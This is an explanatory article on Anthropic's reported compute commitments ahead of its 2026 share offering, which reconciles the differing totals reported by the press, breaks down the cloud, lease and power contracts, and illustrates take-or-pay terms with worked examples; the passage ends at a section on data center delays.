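# Anthropic's reported $750 billion in future compute spending and the gap between its revenue and its capital spending

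## What did the October 2026 reports say?

On October 20, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, could spend as much as $750 billion on computing power in the coming years. The reporter, Anissa Gardizy, drew the figure from a draft prospectus for Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says*, divided the total into more than $600 billion of future infrastructure costs that Anthropic already faced and about $150 billion that deals still under negotiation could add.

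The $750 billion is a possible total over many years. The cloud contracts inside it run for seven to ten years, and the last $150 billion depended on contracts that nobody had yet signed. EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026) also cautions that the estimate is not a finalized spending plan. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in all of 2025, about a hundredth of the $750 billion.

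Echo Wang of Reuters also reviewed the draft, which was confidential at the time. The Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026), reports existing commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it a non-cash accounting charge. The $750 billion total comes from the Journal, which Bloomberg credited when it reported the figure. Anthropic declined to comment on the Journal's report and did not respond to Reuters.

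A day before the Journal's story, a columnist in Singapore's Business Times argued that the gap between Anthropic's revenue and its capital spending might eclipse the share offering. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as capital spending for a company that rents most of its machines.

### What Anthropic sells, and why it needs compute

Anthropic develops large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code in response to instructions. It sells access to these models under the name Claude. Individuals can subscribe. Software developers and companies mostly pay for each token their programs send to or receive from a model. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

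Businesses are Anthropic's main market. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had passed $10 million. Axios (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that this focus could hurt Anthropic as well as help it, because some companies had already begun looking for cheaper models and thinking harder about which tokens to use for which tasks.

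Anthropic's main input is compute, the industry's word for computing power, which it needs both to train AI models and to run them.

A company must first train the model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Engineers feed text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times, on thousands of specialized chips, for weeks or months. The company pays for all of this before the new model earns anything, and some of the money goes to experiments that never become products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave one measure of the cost in August, when it reported that a single agreement for computing resources with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years.

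Anthropic also needs chips to run the model for customers, which is called inference. The chips must do another round of calculation through the model's parameters for every token of an answer, so the cost rises with use. With conventional software, one more copy or user costs the maker very little. If Anthropic sells twice as many tokens, it needs roughly twice as many chips, unless its engineers get more out of each one. Fast revenue growth therefore increases its compute bill.

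Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its ability to build and deploy models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Forlini (2026), citing the same document, reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was also the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

### From confidential draft to first trading

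An S-1 is the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Most of it is the prospectus, which tells investors about the company's business, accounts, risks and contracts.

A company may submit a draft filing confidentially and revise it after receiving comments from the SEC's staff. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post from the day after the Journal's report, that the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations in which executives pitch the shares to investors. The company keeps amending the document after publication, usually to answer the SEC's comments or update its accounts. It can sell shares only once the SEC has declared the registration effective.

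The Journal's report fell in the last days of the private stage. All the dates here are in 2026.

- June 1: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares.
- September: Reuters reported that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion over a decade.
- October 19: The Business Times published its column on revenue and capital spending.
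- October 20: The Journal published Gardizy's report on a newer draft.
- October 26: Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the spaces for the price range and the number of shares were blank.
- November 2: Anthropic filed its first amendment, with results for the third quarter and a stated total for its compute commitments. The price and share count were still missing from the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
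- November 10: Anthropic filed its second amendment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The same day Anthropic (2026) launched the roadshow, proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.
- November 18: Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering, of 980 million shares, at $83 each, and the SEC declared the registration effective.
- November 19: The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.

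Anthropic left 15 days between the public filing and the roadshow, the shortest gap the rule allows. Investors had about three and a half weeks to read the public filing before the shares were priced. Before October 26, they had only press reports and what Anthropic chose to tell them in meetings.

### Buying, leasing and renting the same chip

Reports on Anthropic's spending use several accounting terms that are easy to confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a company needs one AI chip that costs $50,000 and will use it for five years.

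If the company buys the chip, the $50,000 is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on a long-lived asset that the company owns. The company pays all the cash in the first year, but accountants spread the cost over the chip's working life as depreciation, which here reduces profit by $10,000 a year.

The company could instead lease the chip. A lease gives it the right to use a particular asset for a fixed time while somebody else owns it. If the company pays $12,000 a year for five years, it pays $60,000 in all. When the owner hands over the chip, the company records an asset and a matching debt of about $50,000 on its balance sheet, which is what those payments are worth on that day at an interest rate of 6.4%. The other $10,000 is interest. Accountants call a lease "not yet commenced" if the company has signed it but the chip hasn't arrived. The company discloses such a lease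 in the notes to its accounts, but not on its balance sheet.

The company could instead rent computing time from a cloud provider, which owns the chips and decides which ones to use. The rent, $15,000 a year, is an operating expense, which reduces profit in the period when the company uses the service. If the company signs a contract now for five years of service, it has a purchase commitment of $75,000. It also reports this commitment in the notes, and mostly keeps it off the balance sheet until the provider delivers the service.

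| | Bought | Leased | Rented under a five-year contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | $50,000 | none | none |
| Cash paid in year one | $50,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Charge against profit in year one | $10,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| On the balance sheet when use begins | an asset of $50,000 | an asset and a debt of about $50,000 each | nothing |
| Future payments in the notes beforehand | $50,000, if the order is binding | $60,000 | $75,000 |

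(The $12,000 charge for the lease assumes what US rules call an operating lease, with an even cost each year. Under a finance lease, the other kind, slightly more of the cost falls in the early years. Depreciation on a purchased chip also ends up among operating expenses, so the difference between capex and operating expense is largely one of timing.)

The bottom row matters most for reading the Journal's figures. One chip doing the same work for five years can appear as a future bill of $50,000, $60,000 or $75,000, depending on the contract. The larger sums include costs the buyer would otherwise pay separately, such as interest, electricity and a building, as well as the provider's profit. Gardizy's $600 billion consists largely of cloud contracts and chip leases, so most of it belongs in the two right-hand columns, where capital expenditure is zero.

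### Which figures come from the draft, and which from public filings

The draft's figures for past results were accurate. The Journal reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reported $16,286 million and $80,748 million in its public S-1 six days later. There is therefore little reason to doubt that Gardizy and Wang were reading a genuine and nearly finished document.

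Figures for future spending changed much more, because Anthropic was still signing contracts. For example, the Journal found a Google Cloud commitment of $111 billion in the draft. The figure was $114.5 billion in the public S-1 and about $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later, as Rijo noted. Any total from that autumn should therefore be cited with its date and source document.

| Total | Document | Reported by |
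| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $518 billion over a decade | Confidential draft, September | Reuters |
| More than $600 billion, or up to $750 billion with deals under negotiation | Confidential draft, October | The Journal |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Public S-1, October 26 | Forlini |
| Roughly $800 billion | Public S-1, October 26 | Mowshowitz |
| About $895.4 billion | Public amendment, November 2 | Rijo |

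The third and fourth rows come from the same filing. Anthropic left the grand total blank in the October 26 version, so readers added up the parts. Forlini, writing for Fortune on the day of the filing, calculated a total below the Journal's $600 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that the company would need more.

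Anthropic gave the missing total on November 2. The purchase commitments and leases it had signed, including those signed after September 30, totaled approximately $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That was almost $150 billion more than the upper figure from thirteen days earlier, $750 billion, which had included unsigned deals.

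## What makes up the $750 billion, and why do other totals differ?

Cloud contracts made up most of the $750 billion. Parekh, relaying the Journal's account of the draft, puts them at about $450 billion. Anthropic had also agreed to pay more than $160 billion to lease TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. The rest was the possible $150 billion from unsigned deals.

| Part of the draft's total | Amount |
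| --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion |
| Other cloud providers (by subtraction) | about $112 billion |
| All cloud agreements | about $450 billion |
| TPU leases through Broadcom | more than $160 billion |
| Cloud agreements and leases together | more than $610 billion |
| Deals under negotiation | up to $150 billion |
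| Everything | about $760 billion |

The parts add up to slightly more than the published total because of rounding. The Journal reported the $610 billion as more than $600 billion, and $600 billion plus $150 billion is $750 billion.

Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, in this case Nvidia's. The $112 billion for other providers is what remains of the $450 billion after subtracting the amounts for the suppliers Parekh names. His summary doesn't include that figure.

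### The unnamed $112 billion

That remainder is a quarter of the cloud total and slightly larger than the Amazon contract. SpaceX is the most likely supplier, because Anthropic disclosed in the public S-1 that it had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary.

An article from the day of the public filing supports this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. The $389.9 billion is exactly what the four contracts in the S-1 add up to if SpaceX is counted at its maximum:

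$110.0 billion + $114.5 billion + $120.5 billion + $44.9 billion = $389.9 billion

Adding the draft's $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda gives $475.9 billion. Kahn's total therefore needs no other supplier.

The same sum using the draft's figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft is $458.5 billion, a little over the Journal's "about $450 billion". Anthropic signed its SpaceX agreements in stages between May and October, so the draft may have contained a lower maximum than the public filing. Either way, SpaceX very probably accounts for nearly all of the remainder.

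Some of the $450 billion is firmer than the rest. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements from early 2027.

### The individual deals

Anthropic signed its Google Cloud contract in March 2026 and amended it through October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the contract runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and that the minimum stood at $121.3 billion in the November 2 amendment. An earlier press report put the contract at $200 billion over five years. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) compares the press figure with the S-1 but does not call it wrong, because the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

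The Broadcom leases also involve Google's chips, but Anthropic leases the machines themselves instead of buying time on them from Google Cloud. They run for five years. Forlini gives $125.2 billion, excluding interest, as the rent over five years under Anthropic Direct, the company's program for leasing chips and having partners run the data centers. If these are the same leases, interest could explain much of the difference from the Journal's $160 billion. The investment firm InterCapital lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom for 2027 to 2031, with no price. (A gigawatt here measures the electric power that a data center can draw, which is how the industry states the size of large computing deals.)

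Anthropic has committed to additional TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Zinner reports an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, how it is deployed, its price, and whether certain conditions are met. Anthropic leaves this uncertain amount out of its table of contractual commitments.

The top of that range equals the $150 billion that the Journal found was under negotiation a few days earlier. Anthropic may have moved the same deal from one part of the document to another as the talks ended. This is a guess, but the amounts and dates fit. If the guess is right, Anthropic had already agreed to most or all of the $750 billion by the time the public could read the filing.

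Amazon's contract dates from April 2026 and runs from May 2026 to April 2036, making it the longest of the large cloud deals. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion, which Sean calculates is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that Amazon's cloud customers had contracted to spend as of September 30. InterCapital's table lists the capacity as up to five gigawatts, using Amazon's own Trainium chips.

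The price in that deal probably doesn't cover all the capacity. Parekh uses a rule of thumb that each gigawatt takes at least $50 billion of investment in chips, buildings, power and networking. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost Amazon $250 billion or more, over twice Anthropic's minimum. Anthropic might pay less than that, because Trainium chips may be cheaper than the rule assumes and buildings outlast a ten-year contract, but it would probably still have to pay well over $110 billion for all five gigawatts.

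Microsoft's contract dates from November 2025, making it the oldest of the large ones, but service starts only in November 2026. It ends in mid-2033 (Zinner gives May, Sean June). Its minimum rose from $31 billion in the Journal's draft of the prospectus to $44.9 billion in the public filing six days later, a bigger change than in Google's or Amazon's minimum.

The SpaceX deal, which supplies Nvidia chips, grew fastest. In InterCapital's earlier list, it was worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centers. By October the maximum was $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. Zinner reports that spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

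Parekh attributes $45 billion of the $86 billion for the two neoclouds to Nscale, which would leave up to $41 billion for Lambda. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared each supply contract's yearly value with the supplier's revenue. The yearly value was about 23 times revenue for Nscale, 63% of revenue for SpaceX, 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon.

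Anthropic has smaller suppliers too. Cape Fear Advisors found a commitment of about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Akamai disclosed it in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway for 133 megawatts of hydroelectric-powered capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If SpaceX accounts for all of the unnamed $112 billion, these contracts were probably not in the Journal's $450 billion. If they were included, the SpaceX figure in the draft was probably closer to $90 billion.

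Dividing each price by its term gives a different ranking from the totals.

| Supplier | Total | Term | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | about $37 billion at full delivery |
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | more than $160 billion | five years | about $32 billion |
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | a little over seven years | $16.5 billion |
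| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | ten years | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | under seven years | $6.7 billion |
| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | seven years | $1.7 billion |
| Volta Infra | $10 billion | six years | $1.7 billion |

Together, the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX contract alone would cost more than that per year once all its capacity is running, although its total is less than half of the other three combined. A list of contract totals therefore understates how much of Anthropic's near-term spending could go to SpaceX.

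### Why the totals differ

Between September and mid-November 2026, reporters and analysts published at least eight totals for these commitments. They used different versions of the prospectus and counted different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts | Leases | Unsigned or uncertain amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least $518 billion | September | Spending with six partners over about a decade | Unclear | Unclear |
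| More than $600 billion | October 20 | Cloud contracts and Broadcom's TPU leases | Yes | Probably SpaceX near its maximum |
| Up to $750 billion | October 20 | The same, plus deals under negotiation | Yes | Up to $150 billion unsigned |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Cloud purchases | No | SpaceX at its maximum |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of agreements, plus TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | Unclear | The $125 billion to $150 billion TPU estimate |
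| Roughly $800 billion | October 28 | Commitments in the public S-1 | Probably | Unclear |
| About $895.4 billion | November 2 | Signed purchase commitments and leases | Yes | No unsigned deals |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | Purchase and lease obligations | Yes | No unsigned deals |

The September figure from Reuters covered spending with six partners, according to KSL's reprint of the story, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The Information reported $517 billion the same month. The Journal's October total of more than $600 billion covered at least seven suppliers if SpaceX was among them. That broader coverage may explain part of the increase, and new contracts may explain the rest.

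#### Three readings of the October 26 filing

In place of a grand total, the public S-1 contained several large figures. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, sets out the main ones:

- Purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion on June 30, 2026, up from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025.
- Leases not yet commenced of about $321.4 billion on June 30, up from about $50.2 billion.
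- About $245 billion of further minimum obligations from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June 30.

These add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. However, Global Data Center Hub warns against adding them because the filing's measures overlap. For example, Anthropic signed its Google contract before June 30 and amended it afterwards, so some of the same spending could be counted twice.

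The categories in the accounts also differ from those in news reports. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts in the Journal's draft add up to $252 billion, which would account for nearly all of the $265.6 billion of purchase commitments. If those contracts are all counted as purchase commitments, most of what Anthropic owes Nscale, Lambda and SpaceX must be either among the leases or in the agreements signed after June. A deal that a newspaper calls a cloud contract can be a lease in the accounts if it gives the customer control of particular machines. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases to Kahn's $475 billion of cloud purchases is therefore not a reliable way to calculate the full total.

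Kahn also gives a larger figure of up to $750 billion, which includes chip leases. He may be repeating the Journal's total, but about the same total can be reached from the public filing. The $475.9 billion of cloud purchases, the $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct rent and the top TPU estimate of $150 billion add up to $751.1 billion.

(Parekh arrives at $750 billion by yet another route, multiplying 15 gigawatts of planned data centers by $50 billion each. That is an estimate of what it would cost to build the capacity, and much of the money would come from Anthropic's partners and their lenders. Anthropic's own payments are mostly rent, spread over years, so the agreement between the two numbers doesn't confirm either.)

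#### The $417 billion "deal" of December 31, 2025

Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion is the lowest of the attempts to calculate a full total from the public S-1. Forlini adds the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 to a $417 billion deal with various providers, which Forlini says Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025.

That date is almost certainly a misreading. Anthropic's purchase commitments and uncommenced leases at the end of 2025 came to only about $105 billion, by Global Data Center Hub's figures, so it can't have signed $417 billion of contracts by then. Also, among the large cloud deals, only Microsoft's is from 2025. Google's is from March 2026, Amazon's from April, and SpaceX's from May onward.

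Anthropic's most recent audited accounts cover the financial year that ended on December 31, 2025. Companies usually add a note to such accounts listing important contracts signed after the year ended, and the $417 billion is probably a total of such contracts. Anthropic's commitments grew by about $482 billion in the first half of 2026, so there were enough new contracts to produce that figure.

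If so, Forlini's total leaves out the roughly $105 billion that Anthropic had already committed by the end of 2025, and possibly contracts from the summer and autumn. Adding the $105 billion would raise the range to between $647 billion and $672 billion. This would explain why Forlini's total is below the Journal's $600 billion even though it includes the large TPU estimate.

#### What the November totals add

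Anthropic raised its own total from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

These totals are larger than the Journal's partly because they cover more kinds of contract. By June 30 Anthropic had signed about twice as much in leases as the $160 billion the Journal attributed to Broadcom. Global Data Center Hub also describes agreements for dedicated power and data centers with initial terms of 20 years, far longer than the seven to ten years of the cloud contracts in the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) makes the same comparison with the $518 billion from September, which covered roughly a decade.

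The November totals also appear to omit the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its commitments table. If the $900.9 billion does exclude that estimate, adding it would bring expected spending to between $1,026 billion and $1,051 billion. If the TPU capacity is also what was under negotiation in October, this larger total is comparable to the Journal's $750 billion, and the $900.9 billion is comparable to the Journal's $600 billion.

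The SpaceX agreements make the November totals harder to interpret because Anthropic can leave them early. If it gave notice as soon as possible, it could leave the last of them around the end of June 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, it would pay SpaceX less than $30 billion from October 2026 until then. A total of minimum payments would include only that amount, while a total of contract values would include up to $120.5 billion. The difference is roughly $90 billion, more than the whole Microsoft contract, and it is unclear which method Anthropic used.

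### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's November 10 amendment included a rough timetable for the $900.9 billion. Of that total, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion before December 31, 2030, and substantially all of the rest from 2031 through 2045.

The corresponding figures on November 2 were $69.8 billion and $447.5 billion. Sean also gives the $69.8 billion, with the same starting date of September 30. The starting date of the $451.6 billion is less certain, but it is presumably also September 30, and the total presumably includes the first year's $70.7 billion, since EconoTimes describes everything beyond the $451.6 billion as falling after 2030. If so, the payments divide as follows.

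| Period | Payments | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

The first year's bill is nearly ten times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2025. The average annual bill then rises by about two thirds, to $117 billion, as suppliers deliver more of the capacity. The leases that Anthropic had signed but not begun by June 30 all start between 2026 and 2028.

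Half of the money is due after 2030, and the big cloud contracts account for only part of it. If Anthropic spread its minimum spending evenly, it would owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $118 billion from 2031 onward, and nothing after April 2036. The SpaceX agreements would have ended, and the five-year chip leases would be ending by about 2033. Most of the other $331 billion must come from longer contracts, probably those for data centers and electricity.

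Payments average $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, but they decline steeply over that period. They will probably be several times the average in 2031, when the cloud contracts and many of the chip leases will still be running, and much lower in the 2040s. The schedule covers only contracts Anthropic has already signed, so it excludes payments for the new chips the company will need long before 2045.

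Some of the long-term payments are estimates even though the contracts are binding. Global Data Center Hub reports that prices in certain 20-year agreements rise every year, and that Anthropic must cover the fuel costs, with no cap, of some dedicated natural gas power plants. The final bill will therefore depend partly on gas prices into the 2040s.

The $900.9 billion total is as of November 10. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later, the day before it priced its shares.

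## Which payments are owed even if the computing power goes unused?

The terms of each contract determine which bills Anthropic could avoid if it needed less computing power than it ordered. The payment schedule doesn't separate those bills from the rest. Many of the largest contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Gas producers have long sold on such terms because they must drill wells before they can deliver anything, and cloud providers must likewise build data centers before they can deliver computing power.

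A take-or-pay contract for computing power usually works like this:

1. The buyer reserves capacity for several years and promises to spend at least a stated sum.
2. The supplier buys chips and builds a data center, or rents space in one.
3. The supplier delivers the capacity, often in several blocks, or tranches. The buyer may test each block before accepting it.
4. The buyer starts paying for the blocks it has received.
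5. The supplier periodically compares the buyer's spending with the minimum. If the buyer has spent less, it pays the difference, known as a shortfall payment or true-up.

### An example at full and partial use

Suppose a company rents 100,000 AI chips for five years at $15,000 per chip per year, the rent in the earlier example. Its minimum payment is $1.5 billion a year. Suppose also that each chip in use brings in $30,000 a year from customers.

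| | 100% use | 60% use | 60% use, with no minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Charge for use | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Shortfall payment | none | $0.6 billion | none |
| Total bill | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cost per chip in use | $15,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
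| Left after paying for compute | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

When use falls from 100% to 60%, the amount left over falls by 80%, because revenue shrinks while the bill stays the same. Below 50% use, the company loses money on the contract. A growing company benefits from the fixed bill, since going from 60% to 100% use adds $1.2 billion of revenue at no extra cost.

The example is stricter than some real contracts because its minimum covers every chip. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon probably doesn't cover all five gigawatts in their deal, so Anthropic could use somewhat less than the full capacity without owing a shortfall payment. It could also train new models on chips that customers don't need, although that wouldn't bring in revenue right away.

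### The firmest commitments

Anthropic's minimums for Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) add up to $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that this is about 31% of the $895.4 billion total in the November 2 amendment.

Anthropic told investors in its September draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." It described similar terms for Amazon, according to the Reuters story that KSL reprinted. Zinner notes that both contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions to the shortfall payments. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Falling demand for Claude is not grounds for ending them, even though most of Anthropic's own customers can cut their use at short notice.

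The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any tranche that Microsoft hasn't delivered, but Anthropic must still pay for the tranches it has received.

The Microsoft minimum was $31.4 billion in September. Anthropic has probably ordered more capacity since then, in an amendment too recent for the draft that the Journal saw. A longer contract can't explain much of the $13.5 billion increase, because Reuters already gave May 2033 as the end date in September. Spread over about six and a half years, the increase adds roughly $2 billion a year.

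Anthropic may have obtained the right to cancel late tranches in the same negotiation. In September, Reuters reported that the draft allowed cancellation only for Microsoft's "uncured material breach". Anthropic could reasonably have accepted a larger minimum in return for protection against late delivery, but the draft may already have included that protection without Reuters mentioning it.

The Broadcom chip leases are about as firm as the cloud minimums. Anthropic put them at about $161.2 billion in the September draft and told investors that neither side could cancel them except after a default.

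Reuters reported that Anthropic estimated about 80% of its $518 billion of planned spending was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for individual partners in these four contracts explain that percentage.

| Partner | Amount in the September draft | Could Anthropic avoid it by using less? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | No |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No |
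| Amazon | $110.0 billion | No |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | No |
| SpaceX's xAI | up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | Unclear |

All six rows add up to about $518 billion, so Reuters' total included the chip leases and counted SpaceX at its maximum. The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.9% of that total. The AMD agreement, under which AMD would also buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, appears to fall outside the 80%.

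Anthropic has also accepted take-or-pay terms in some of its 20-year agreements for dedicated power and data centers, and these contracts could bind it the longest. Its Broadcom chips are on five-year leases, so it will have to replace them several times, or find another use for the electricity, before such a power contract ends. Global Data Center Hub also found that Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under a power contract held by a US company that rents out data center space, so Anthropic may have to pay for that company's electricity if the company fails to.

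### Deals with exits or conditions

Anthropic's first deal for computing capacity from SpaceX was unusually easy to cancel. In its share-sale filing of May 2026, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term. But either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so at that stage Anthropic was bound to pay for only about three months at a time.

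The later agreements are larger and slightly firmer.

| Document | Maximum | Right to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's filing, May | nearly $45 billion | Either side, on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's draft, September | up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's public S-1, October 26 | up to $120.5 billion | None until January or March 2027, then either side on 90 days' notice |

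If Anthropic left at the earliest dates, it would owe at most about $28 billion from October 2026 to June 2027, less than a quarter of the maximum.

SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose a large block of computing power in three months. SpaceX could use the chips itself, because it trains its Grok models at the same Colossus data centers. Anthropic warned in the September draft that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to compute. The SpaceX agreements leave it more exposed to that risk than the long cloud contracts do.

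Flexible capacity also costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that the company told investors this compute cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic can get a lower price by accepting a minimum commitment, but it gives up the freedom to leave.

Anthropic reportedly agreed to rent six years of computing capacity from Nscale at a West Virginia campus that had not yet been built (Hsiao, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*). Parekh reports that Anthropic can walk away from the deal under a condition tied to the project.

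Nscale can't collect the $45 billion merely because Anthropic signed. In its September filing, Nscale put the possible payments under four contracts at up to about $44.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). The payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping it available, and under one contract the customer must also accept the capacity first.

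The additional TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion, is harder to classify. Anthropic is more firmly bound than it would be if it were still negotiating, but it has no fixed minimum like the one it has with Google Cloud.

### Deals still under negotiation

On October 20, either side could still have changed or dropped the unsigned deals behind the last $150 billion of the Journal's total.

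Nscale was in one such negotiation at the time. Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026) quotes a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that a second contract could be worth about $45 billion. Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026) adds that the contract would involve a new 460-megawatt facility with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

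These talks weaken the earlier guess that the whole $150 billion became the TPU estimate in the public filing. If $45 billion of it was for Nscale, the remaining $105 billion is less than the low end of the TPU estimate. The Journal's figure may have covered several negotiations, only some of which had led to contracts by October 26.

Anthropic's total commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the amendments of November 2 and November 10, far less than the value of the second Nscale deal. If Anthropic would have included the deal's full value in that total, it either signed the deal by November 2 or had not signed it by November 10.

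### What happens when a data center is late

Payments generally start when the supplier delivers, so a delay in finishing a data center usually delays the bill. Sean says that under the three large cloud contracts, the providers earn the money only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity. SpaceX's reduced fee in May and June followed the same principle.

A late data center hurts Anthropic most when demand is strong, and can help when demand is weak. In the example above, a six-month delay saves the company $0.75 billion in rent. If it could have sold all the capacity, it also loses $1.5 billion of revenue and ends up $0.75 billion worse off. If customers would have used only 40% of the chips, it loses $0.6 billion of revenue and ends up $0.15 billion better off.

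Anthropic told investors in 2026 that customers wanted more computing power than it had, so the costly case applies for now. Anthropic also buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months before delivery, so it can't quickly replace delayed capacity on ordinary terms. It would have to turn customers away, slow its research or rent short-term capacity at a higher price. Renting could raise its compute bill for the year.

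Anthropic also takes on more of the risk of delays when it assembles a data center itself. A cloud provider has to bring together the building, electricity and chips before it can charge for computing time. Under Anthropic Direct, these can come from separate companies under separate contracts, and Anthropic secures the building before the chips. It could owe rent on empty space if the chips are late, or lease payments on chips it can't switch on if they arrive first. The amount would depend on the start dates and delay clauses in each contract.

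#### Evidence of delays

At least 47 large US data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to Parekh, who also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned pipeline is credible.

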